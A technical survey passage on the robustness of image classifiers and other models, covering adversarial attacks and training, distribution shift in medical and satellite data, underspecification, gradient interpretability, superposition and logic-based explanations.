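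Image classifiers trained to resist attacks still misclassify many altered images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of such models, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks (*VanillaBench*, 2026). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attacks may change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels. Entries that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from the leaderboard in March 2026 correctly classify 87% to 94% of the unaltered pictures and 63% to 66% under attack. ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, is harder. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), eleven RobustBench classifiers correctly classify 70% to 79% of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 39% to 54% under attack, even though the attacks may change each pixel by only four levels.

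These models all had special training, yet they still score 21 to 37 percentage points lower under attack. In *PRBench* (2025), networks with ordinary training score at or near zero under attack but much higher under random perturbations.

### Blur, noise and unfamiliar distortions

Most damage to images is accidental, and it can make a network fail. A ResNet-50 that correctly classifies 76% of ordinary ImageNet photographs gets only 10% right at the strongest level of motion blur in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of 15 corruptions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) report these figures in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested smaller changes. When they gradually changed the scale of a photograph, a smaller network, ResNet-18, had a 15.6% chance of changing its answer from one frame to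 the next.

An explanation of a sharp photograph gives little warning of this. A faithful saliency map might highlight a dog's head, where a person would also look, but it doesn't show whether the network recognises the head by its outline or by the fine texture of the fur. Blur destroys that texture long before it destroys the outline.

ImageNet-C has become a weaker test since 2019 because developers now train many image models on huge web collections that already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that a good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean only that a model has seen the corruptions before. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips. They then tested 58 models, and 19 people in a laboratory, on a simplified task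 with 16 classes.

The models' scores had bunched together on ImageNet-C but spread out widely on the new images. The best models matched or beat the best people, a large change from six years earlier, when Hendrycks and Dietterich called "superhuman" classifiers "decidedly subhuman". The comparison with people needs some care, because the new benchmark deliberately includes distortions that people find hard, and each person saw an image for only 2.5 seconds. The average model still did much worse on the new distortions than on the old ones.

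### New hospitals, regions and cameras

Real changes of setting are usually messier than blur. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the people, places or equipment differ between training and use. They trained standard models on each, with these results among others:

| Task | What changes | Measure | Without the shift | With the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
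| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Year and region | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Finding heads of wheat in photographs | Place and time | Average accuracy by site | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Identifying wild animals | Camera | F1 score (combines misses and false alarms) | 47.0 | 31.0 |

A fall in accuracy could mean that the new images are harder. Wheat heads, for example, are harder to pick out in densely planted fields. For the wheat and satellite tasks, Koh and colleagues checked this by training a second model on a mixture that included images from the new setting. The second model did much better on the same kind of test images, so the shift caused the fall, not the difficulty of the images. The tumour comparison used slides from different hospitals, so harder slides may account for some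 of the 23-point fall.

These drops in accuracy don't show how often a change of setting lowers accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets where it did. They left out several others, including some with shifts in product and business reviews, because accuracy barely changed.

A correct explanation of a model's predictions on one hospital's slides doesn't show how another hospital's slides differ. Some failures can also appear only when changes combine. In the satellite data, the gap in the model's performance between regions appeared only when the images also came from later years, so someone studying the model's reasons on the earlier images would not have seen it.

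#### The pneumonia detector

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested a real version of the classifier in the X-ray example. They trained a network on images from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on a combined set of held-out images from both and on 3,807 images from Indiana. The network's AUC, which measures how well it ranks images with pneumonia above those without it, fell from 0.931 on the held-out images to 0.815 on the Indiana images.

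The network's score probably fell in Indiana because its earlier AUC of 0.931 overstated how well it could tell patients apart within a single institution. On held-out images from Mount Sinai alone its AUC was 0.805, and on NIH's alone it was 0.733. Radiologists' reports mentioned pneumonia for 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and only 1.2% of NIH's, so a model can rank the mixed images well by recognising where each came from. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking them by institution alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the institution doesn't help with the Indiana images, which all came from one hospital network.

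They checked the idea by varying the rate of pneumonia at each institution in new training sets. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the held-out AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way.

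A saliency map might not have revealed the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. They divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia network could therefore have picked up an institution's style from the lungs themselves, and a map that highlighted the lungs would have looked reassuring. Some maps did highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but they couldn't show how much performance fell in Indiana.

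### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Recognising the hospital could improve the pneumonia network's accuracy on its training data. Networks can also differ in robustness when the training data don't favour one solution over another. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that one training process can produce many models with the same held-out accuracy but different behaviour on other data.

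They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on the same photographs with the same settings. The only difference was the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and other random choices in training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on corruptions at the highest severity:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
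| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied 24 times as much on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on any corruption they compared, or between its accuracy on different corruptions. A developer therefore could not have used one score to predict another.

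The problem affects medical models too. Researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting values. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the networks had nearly identical calibration on each of four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

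A hospital that retrains its X-ray classifier can get a less robust model, even if the data, design and held-out accuracy stay the same. A description of how the developers built the model would be true of both versions. Explanations of the two networks might differ, but someone would still have to know which differences matter when an image is pixelated or comes from a new camera. D'Amour and colleagues suggest running tests designed for the intended use, and see explanations as one possible way to specify during training which features a model should use.

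How common the problem is is uncertain. In eight datasets that Koh and colleagues compared, results varied only slightly more between training runs under the shift (2.6 points on average) than without it (2.0 points). They left out two other datasets whose scores came from small subgroups and so varied more anyway. They think the increase may have been small because their models trained on data from several settings, and because they chose between versions of a model using images from yet another setting. If so, hospitals could reduce the problem by sharing data.

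### One image and its neighbours

A local explanation covers only one input, so it can miss failures on the unexamined inputs that robustness also depends on. A gradient gives some information about nearby inputs, but it is unreliable if the model's behaviour changes within the permitted distance from the original input, as it did in the networks that *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* examines.

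Explaining more images doesn't solve this. If each of an X-ray's 10,000 pixels can change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, each pixel has five possible values, so the X-ray has $5^{10{,}000}$ permitted versions, a number with 6,990 digits. An attack program searches for the harmful versions without trying them all, whereas an auditor who explains ordinary X-rays will practically never come across one.

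### Would a complete explanation be enough?

A defender of explanations can reply that a complete explanation would, in principle, let people work out a model's worst case. For some models, people can do this in practice.

This check took one division for the linear classifier, and it is also easy for a small decision tree. Suppose a tree puts a pneumonia patient at high risk if their blood oxygen is below 92% or they are over 75, and at low risk otherwise. A 60-year-old with a reading of 95% is at low risk, and a measurement error of up to three points can't change that. A doctor can do the same check for every patient and count how many are close to a threshold. Developers can also train trees to keep these margins wide.

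Deep networks are harder because they involve so many cases. In many networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches. A person could in principle treat each combination of on and off units as a separate linear model, but 300 units allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained had 6,963,081 parameters.

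Verification software calculates limits on the output for a whole set of inputs at once, so it doesn't have to list the combinations. If the lower limit on the score is above the threshold, no permitted change can alter the answer. The limits are often loose, though, so the software may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. When it succeeds, it has deduced robustness from the weights, which describe the model completely in the same sense as the linear classifier's weights do, and the proof holds even if nobody understands the network.

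An explanation that people can understand is usually much shorter than the network, and the details it leaves out may be the ones that matter. Suppose a readable summary $g$ stays within $\eta$ of the network's score:

$$|f(x') - g(x')| \le \eta \quad \text{for every permitted version } x' \text{ of the image.}$$

If $g$ stays more than $\eta$ above the threshold for all those versions, the network's answer is safe too. But people normally measure $\eta$ on ordinary images. On altered images, the network may behave in ways the summary doesn't cover, so someone must test or prove that the inequality holds there before using $g$ to guarantee anything.

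No account of the network alone could have predicted the fall in Indiana, which also depended on how common pneumonia was at each institution.

### What testing can't do

A robustness test covers only the changes that the tester tries. ImageNet-C includes three kinds of noise and four kinds of blur, but *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) criticizes it for leaving out partly covered objects and shifted or rotated images. Hendrycks and Dietterich put small shifts and rotations into a separate benchmark. Tamponi and colleagues argue that no universal list of relevant changes is possible, because a self-driving car needs protection from attackers and a model that forecasts an epidemic may not.

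Passing one robustness test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand image corruptions but not a move to a new dataset. They also cite a training method that improves robustness on a standard set of photographs but consistently harms it on satellite images. Results also depend on how testers measure the size of a change. For ten models, *Auto-ART* reports an average gap of 23.5 percentage points when testers take the worst result across several such measures.

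Tests of the same change also differ in strictness. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, one ImageNet classifier kept 48.4% accuracy against a single kind of attack but only 42.4% against AutoAttack with the same budget. A tester who used only the weaker attack would have overestimated the classifier's robustness by six points.

A low score on a robustness test doesn't show why the model failed. Zech and colleagues knew that Mount Sinai treated sicker patients, many of them too unstable to leave the ward for an X-ray, and that their software had labelled Mount Sinai's images as pneumonia more readily than the other institutions had labelled theirs. They could not fully work out what else had biased the network. When the performance of their COVID-19 classifier fell in a similar way, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps and edited images to look for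 the cause.

Further tests can narrow the possible causes of a failure if someone has a theory to check. Zech and colleagues tested one by varying the rate of pneumonia. Koh and colleagues tested another using records of people whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. A model that predicted who had a weapon was less accurate for some racial groups and places than for others, which looked like the effect of a distribution shift. But training new models specifically on the worst-affected groups didn't reduce the differences. The researchers concluded that the shift wasn't the cause, and suspected that biased policing had made the records for those groups noisier.

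A good test result can also be misleading. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Like the asthma rule, such a network could pass tests at many hospitals and then miss an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet.

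## Does training a model to be robust make it easier to explain?

For image classifiers, robust training usually makes one kind of explanation easier to recognise. An ordinary network's gradient looks like static when drawn as a picture, while the gradient of a network trained to resist attacks often shows the edges of the object in the photograph. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, but it's less clear how much such a picture explains.

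### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a network while they train it and teach it to give the right answer anyway. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is the worst-case loss around one image, and training looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep its average low. Developers take a batch of training images and attack each one using the current network. Each step of the attack is

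$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^t),\, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls the image back inside the budget. After several steps, the developers keep the altered image with its original label and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on it. They then compute new perturbations for the next batch, because a perturbation that worked against the old parameters may not work against the new ones.

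The method works only if the attack finds something close to the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues checked this on five images from each of two datasets, starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each image. The losses it reached were tightly clustered, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack wasn't overlooking far worse perturbations. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10. These networks needed much more capacity than networks that only classify unaltered images.

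### Gradients that people can recognise

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for networks that classified digits, CIFAR-10 pictures and part of ImageNet. They did not process the gradients beyond rescaling the values and clipping the extremes. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other features that a person would notice.

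They also attacked both kinds of network, allowing much larger changes to the images than they had in training. The images altered to fool the ordinary networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those altered to fool the robust networks often looked like real examples of another class.

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that choosing which perturbations a network should resist builds in an assumption about human vision. People ignore tiny changes to pixels, so a network that has learned to ignore them too should be closer to human perception. They called their experiments "only exploratory". Two years later, the review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims about robust models matching human perception still rested mostly on pictures, and that nobody had yet studied the question in depth.

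An artificial problem in the same paper shows how robust training can also shorten an explanation. In it, one strong feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Another 10,000 weak features each equal $+0.04$ or $-0.04$, depending on the label, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature gives the right answer only about 52% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.01, a quarter of the signal, so the average is right more than 99.9% of the time.

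An ordinarily trained model therefore relies on the average of the weak features. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.08 reverses the signal, and accuracy falls below 0.1%. An adversarially trained model relies on the strong feature instead, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Its predictions can be explained by that one feature, while the ordinary model's depend on 10,000 tiny weights. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier for this problem with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack.

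### Useful patterns that people can't see

Real photographs may contain weak features of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $h$ that turns an image into a number. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, and $h$ scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot h(x)\,] > 0,$$

which means that it correlates with the label. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of every image:

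$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y \cdot h(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any predictive feature, robust or not. If a faint pattern in the pixels predicts "cat" as well as the cat's ears do, training does not favor the ears. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks rely heavily on such patterns, and that adversarial attacks work by altering them.

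#### Rebuilding the training images

To test this, they tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented both images in nearly the same way. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. The altered images contained the features the robust network used, while any other features came from the random starting images and so had no connection with the labels. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. For comparison, they repeated the process with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

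| Training images | Training method | Accuracy on unaltered test images | Under attack, budget 0.25 | Under attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network's features | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network's features | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

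The budgets are straight-line ($L_2$) distances. The new network gained some robustness from training on images rebuilt from the robust network's features, even without being attacked during training, but it was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network.

#### Training on labels that look wrong

Their other experiment kept only the fragile features. They altered each photograph almost invisibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, many of the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" on a clear picture of a dog. They trained a new network on these relabelled photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

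When Ilyas and colleagues chose the wrong classes at random, the network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, it got 87.9% right. A little of this accuracy could have come from visible features, because the perturbations might have altered those slightly. They therefore also tested a version where every image of a class received the same wrong label, so that relying on visible features would give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on ImageNet. The network could only have learned this from the tiny perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also predict the class of real photographs.

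A faithful explanation of an ordinary classifier has to include patterns that mean nothing to people, because the classifier uses them. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods for tidying up explanations may hide these patterns. They conclude that developers have to change how they train the model if they want explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people.

#### Are they real features?

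Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubt that these patterns capture anything important about the images. They trained networks on robust-only and fragile-only datasets, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden patches of an image. They fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. Li and colleagues therefore regard the fragile features as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

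They also repeated the rebuilding experiment with stronger attacks. In one test, a network trained with labels on the robust-only images was only 12.4% accurate under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to four brightness levels. They conclude that the data alone don't account for adversarial vulnerability.

These results weaken the claim that fragile features are as real as ears and tails. But fragile features still pose a problem for explanation, because a classifier trained with labels uses them regardless of how other training methods treat them.

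### Why a larger safety margin can give a clearer picture

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a geometrical reason for the recognisable gradients. They start with a linear classifier whose score is $w \cdot x$ and whose answer depends on whether the score is positive or negative. As in the scanner-border example, robustness is the distance from an input to the decision boundary, where the score is zero:

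$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|}.$$

The gradient of the score is simply $w$. Etmann and colleagues define the alignment between an input and the gradient as

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla(w \cdot x)|}{\|\nabla(w \cdot x)\|} = \frac{|x \cdot w|}{\|w\|},$$

which is the same number. Alignment equals the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between $x$ and the gradient (ignoring its sign), so it is largest when the gradient points along the input. For an image, the gradient then looks like the image itself.

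Take $w = (3, 4)$ and $x = (2, 1)$. The score is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 1 = 10$ and the length of $w$ is 5, so the distance and the alignment are both 2. The nearest point on the boundary is $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the score is $2.4 - 2.4 = 0$. If $w$ were $(4, -3)$ instead, it would have the same length but be less aligned with $x$. The score would be 5, and the distance and the alignment would both fall to 1.

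Adding a constant $b$ to the score breaks the equality. The distance becomes $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$, while the alignment stays the same because a constant doesn't affect the gradient. With $w = (3, 4)$ and $b = -5$, the distance is 1 and the alignment is still 2.

#### What carries over to deep networks

Many deep networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If such a network has no added constants, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles each class's score. Etmann and colleagues prove that a version of the equality holds for these networks. This version uses the gradient of the difference between the scores of the predicted class and its closest rival, and it measures the distance as if the network stayed linear all the way to the boundary, which is rarely true. Real networks have added constants, so the theory gives only an upper limit on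 this estimated distance, and the limit can be loose.

The experiments tested this connection on networks with different amounts of robustness, including 16 trained on handwritten digits and several versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary. It also rose on the digits, but levelled off among the most robust networks. The relation was much weaker for single images than on average, and stronger in networks that behaved more linearly. A clear gradient for one patient's X-ray is therefore poor evidence that the classifier is robust on that X-ray.

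Alignment is also an imperfect measure of whether people can understand a gradient. In a picture of a digit, black background pixels have the value zero, so they add nothing to $x \cdot w$. Yet an empty area can matter, since a gap in the outline distinguishes a 3 from an 8. Rescaling the brightness values also changes the alignment, even if the picture looks the same to a person.

### Which directions the network ignores

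Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, trace recognisable gradients to a particular kind of robustness. Real photographs are only a small fraction of all possible pixel grids. Turning a dog's head slightly gives another realistic photograph, while adding random specks gives an image no camera would produce. The paper calls the set of realistic images a manifold. Off-manifold changes are those that take an image outside this set.

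For very small random noise, the average squared change in a model's output is proportional to the squared length of its gradient. The same is true of the off-manifold part of the noise and the off-manifold part of the gradient. The share of the model's sensitivity that goes to unrealistic changes is therefore

$$\frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

Suppose the gradient is 3 in a direction along which real images vary and 4 in a perpendicular direction along which they don't. The second direction accounts for $16/25$, or 64%, of the gradient's squared length. If training cuts the 4 to 1, that share falls to $1/10$, and the gradient mostly shows a realistic change that a person could recognise. For very small noise, a model is therefore relatively insensitive to unrealistic changes exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold of real images.

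Robust training discourages sensitivity to all changes in the input, realistic or unrealistic. A classifier has to respond to some realistic changes to tell a dog from a cat, but responding to unrealistic ones doesn't help it. Srinivas and colleagues therefore argue that robust training removes sensitivity to unrealistic changes first, though they acknowledge that they haven't proved this for deep networks.

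Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. They trained networks with several robustness methods and compared each network's gradients with those of an image generator, which stood in for an ideal classifier. Networks with little or no robust training were accurate but more sensitive to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones. Networks with moderate robust training were more sensitive to realistic changes, stayed accurate and had the gradients most like the generator's. With too much robust training, the networks stopped responding to realistic changes too, their accuracy dropped sharply and their gradients became less recognisable.

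More robustness doesn't always mean clearer gradients. Whether a gradient is recognisable also depends on the task. In a photo of a dog on a lawn, Srinivas and colleagues expect the gradient to highlight the dog and leave out the lawn only if the lawn has no connection with the label. If the whole image helps to predict the class, even an ideal classifier's gradient would highlight all of it.

### Can clearer gradients make a model robust?

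A developer might hope to use the connection in reverse, by training for recognisable gradients and getting robustness as a result. One related method adds a penalty for large gradients:

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\|^2.$$

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, which can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of $\delta$, so shrinking the gradient limits the damage. Tsipras and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez that penalised the gradients of digit and character classifiers. The gradients came to match human perception better, and attacks aimed at a chosen class produced images that resembled that class. The penalty applied only to the size of the gradients, not to whether they were recognisable, so the experiment is further evidence that robust training leads to clearer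 gradients, rather than that clearer gradients lead to robustness.

A 2023 study by Roy Ganz, Bahjat Kawar and Michael Elad tested the reverse more directly. According to Srinivas and colleagues, it found that training a network to have approximately recognisable gradients can increase its robustness.

A gradient that aligns with the input does not guarantee robustness. For a linear classifier with score $w \cdot x + b$, let $w$ and $x$ both be $(2, 1)$, so that the gradient points exactly along the input, and let $b = -4.9$. The score is $5 - 4.9 = 0.1$, and the distance to the boundary is only about 0.04, so a tiny change to the input can flip the answer.

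### Many features in few units

Recent work looks for a common cause inside the network. A layer can store more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction across many units. These directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Superposition makes single units hard to interpret because each helps represent many features.

Superposition could also make a network fragile. A layer of 51 units can store 102 features so that any two overlap by about 0.1, positively or negatively. To read one feature, the network measures how far the layer's output extends in that feature's direction, and the other 101 features interfere slightly. An attacker who changes each of them by just 0.05, in whichever direction does harm, shifts the reading by about

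$$101 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 \approx 0.5,$$

without touching the feature itself. As with the linear classifier of 10,000 pixels, many harmless-looking changes add up to a large one.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tests this in small artificial networks by varying how often each feature appears in the data. When features are rare, a network can pack more of them together because they seldom interfere with one another. Vulnerability to adversarial examples rose as packing increased, except for a sharp dip when features were arranged in pairs pointing in opposite directions, so each interfered with only one other.

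*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on toy models and on vision transformers, a common kind of image network. It concludes that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, but doesn't claim it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms, for perturbations up to a tenth of the average input's size. It also reports a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and an indirect measure of how many features share each dimension. Adversarial training lowers this measure.

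If adversarial training reduces superposition in large networks too, it could make their internal parts easier to interpret, a greater benefit than a clearer gradient. Less superposition would also help explain why Mądry and colleagues needed bigger networks, since features that overlap less take up more room. So far, though, the evidence comes mainly from small models and indirect measures. According to the survey, the formula for an attack on overlapping features doesn't by itself show that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

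### What a clear gradient leaves out

Rudin's objection to saliency maps also applies to recognisable gradients, because they show which areas of an image the network is sensitive to but not how it uses them. These gradients also describe only the robust network, so a hospital that keeps using its ordinary classifier can't use them to explain that classifier's decisions.

Adversarial training doesn't remove large shortcuts either. An attack that can change each pixel by at most two brightness levels can't erase the marker in the corner of an X-ray, so a network can resist every permitted attack and still rely on the marker. The network's gradient may at least show the marker more clearly, which would help someone checking for shortcuts.

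Most of the evidence also comes from images, where people ignore a small change to every pixel. Other data may not work this way. A fall in blood pH from 7.4 to 7.2 is numerically small, but a doctor would treat it as serious, and deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that outside images, robust features don't match patterns people perceive in the same way, and that adversarial training can make explanations less faithful. To support the first claim, Cresswell cites two papers on attacks, one against reading-comprehension systems and the other against speech recognition. These papers are a reason for caution, but they provide little evidence about how people would understand robustly trained models of text or sound.

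### Small trees and risk scores

For tabular data, a developer can try to build a model that is robust and readable from the start. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) study which datasets make this possible. They call data separated if any two examples with different labels differ by at least a fixed amount in some feature. A robust and accurate classifier then exists, because a small enough change can't turn an example of one class into an example of the other.

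But separation doesn't guarantee a readable model. Suppose each example has 30 features, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label depends on whether the number of $-1$s is odd or even. The classes are well separated, since changing the label means flipping at least one feature between $+1$ and $-1$. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs more than 100 million nodes to reach even 60% accuracy on such data.

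A small model is possible under the stronger condition that a weighted sum of the features separates the classes with a gap, or margin, between them. The paper's algorithm then produces a risk score, a short list of conditions worth a few points each. One example predicts whether a bank's customer will open an account after a marketing call. It gives 4 points if the bank has called before, 4 if an employment index is below $-1$, and 2 each if the customer is at least 75, the call is in the first quarter of the year, or the previous call succeeded. The prediction is "yes" if the total is above 7.

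The algorithm makes the score robust by shifting each training example towards the opposite answer. Developers first arrange the features so that higher values always count towards "yes". Before training, they lower every feature of each "yes" example by a small amount $\tau$ and raise every feature of each "no" example by the same amount. If the finished score still gives "yes" for a lowered example, it must also give "yes" for any version of the original whose features have each changed by up to $\tau$, because none of those features is lower than in the lowered example. The same reasoning applies in reverse to "no" examples.

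Moshkovitz and colleagues compared their risk scores with three other readable models on 13 datasets. Their method gave the simplest model on nine datasets and the most robust on eleven. Its accuracy was the best or within three percentage points of the best on nine. The table compares it with ordinary decision trees on four of the datasets. Size is the average number of decision points in the tree or terms in the score. Robustness is the average smallest change to the input that flips a correct answer, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

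| Dataset | Tree: size | Tree: accuracy | Tree: robustness | Risk score: size | Risk score: accuracy | Risk score: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 20.3 | 76% | 0.23 | 9.5 | 82% | 0.32 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 11.3 | 89% | 0.15 | 6.8 | 86% | 0.28 |
| Spam email | 153.9 | 92% | 0.00 | 5.6 | 79% | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | 31.2 | 74% | 0.08 | 2.1 | 65% | 0.15 |

On the heart data, the risk score was simpler, more robust and more accurate than the tree. On the spam data, it was much shorter but 13 points less accurate. On the diabetes data, it was no more accurate than always predicting the most common class, which makes up 65% of the examples.

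On the spam data, raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.25 increased robustness from 0.006 to 0.33 and cut the average size from 22.5 terms to 2.3. The added noise probably shortened the list directly, because the algorithm stops when no remaining condition predicts much better than chance.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. Real data rarely meet the margin condition exactly. The researchers had to set aside about 6% of the spam examples before a weighted sum could separate the rest, and even then the margin was only 0.000002. The theorem's upper bound on the size of the risk score grows with one over the square of the margin, so for these emails the bound is hundreds of billions of conditions.

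## Can an explanation be computed from a robustness check?

An explanation can be computed from a robustness check if it is a list of features that determine the model's output. Such a list is correct only if changing the other features cannot alter the output. This is a robustness claim, so verification software (a verifier) can check it.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Suppose a hospital admits pneumonia patients by the rule

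$$f(x) = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3),$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the patient's blood oxygen is low, $x_2$ is 1 if the patient is over 75, and $x_3$ is 1 if the patient is confused. A patient with all three, written $(1, 1, 1)$, gets the output 1, "admit".

A sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of features $S$ that guarantees the output whatever values the other features take. If $v$ is the patient's record, then

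$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S.$$

The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. This patient has two sufficient reasons, $\{1,2\}$ (low oxygen and age over 75) and $\{1,3\}$ (low oxygen and confusion). Low oxygen alone isn't enough, because the rule doesn't admit a patient who is neither over 75 nor confused.

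A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can flip the output if they change while the rest stay the same. Here the contrastive sets are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$. Normal oxygen would be enough to send the patient home, but if oxygen stayed the same, both age and confusion would have to change.

Every sufficient reason shares a feature with every contrastive set. If one didn't, all the features in some contrastive set would be free to change, and the output could flip. The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive set, and the same holds with the two terms swapped. A complete list of one kind is therefore enough to work out the other. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this duality to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty systems.

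Contrastive sets connect explanations with attacks. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that if changing $k$ features can flip the output, some adversarial example differs from the original in at most $k$ features. Researchers in this field use "adversarial example" for any permitted change that alters the answer, even if the new answer is correct.

*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a related result about a whole model rather than one patient. In the paper, an explanation is a minimal set of values that guarantees an output for every input that has them, such as "low oxygen, over 75" for "admit". A counterexample is a minimal set that guarantees a different output, such as "not over 75, not confused". Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature, because otherwise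 a patient could match both and the model would have to give that patient two different outputs.

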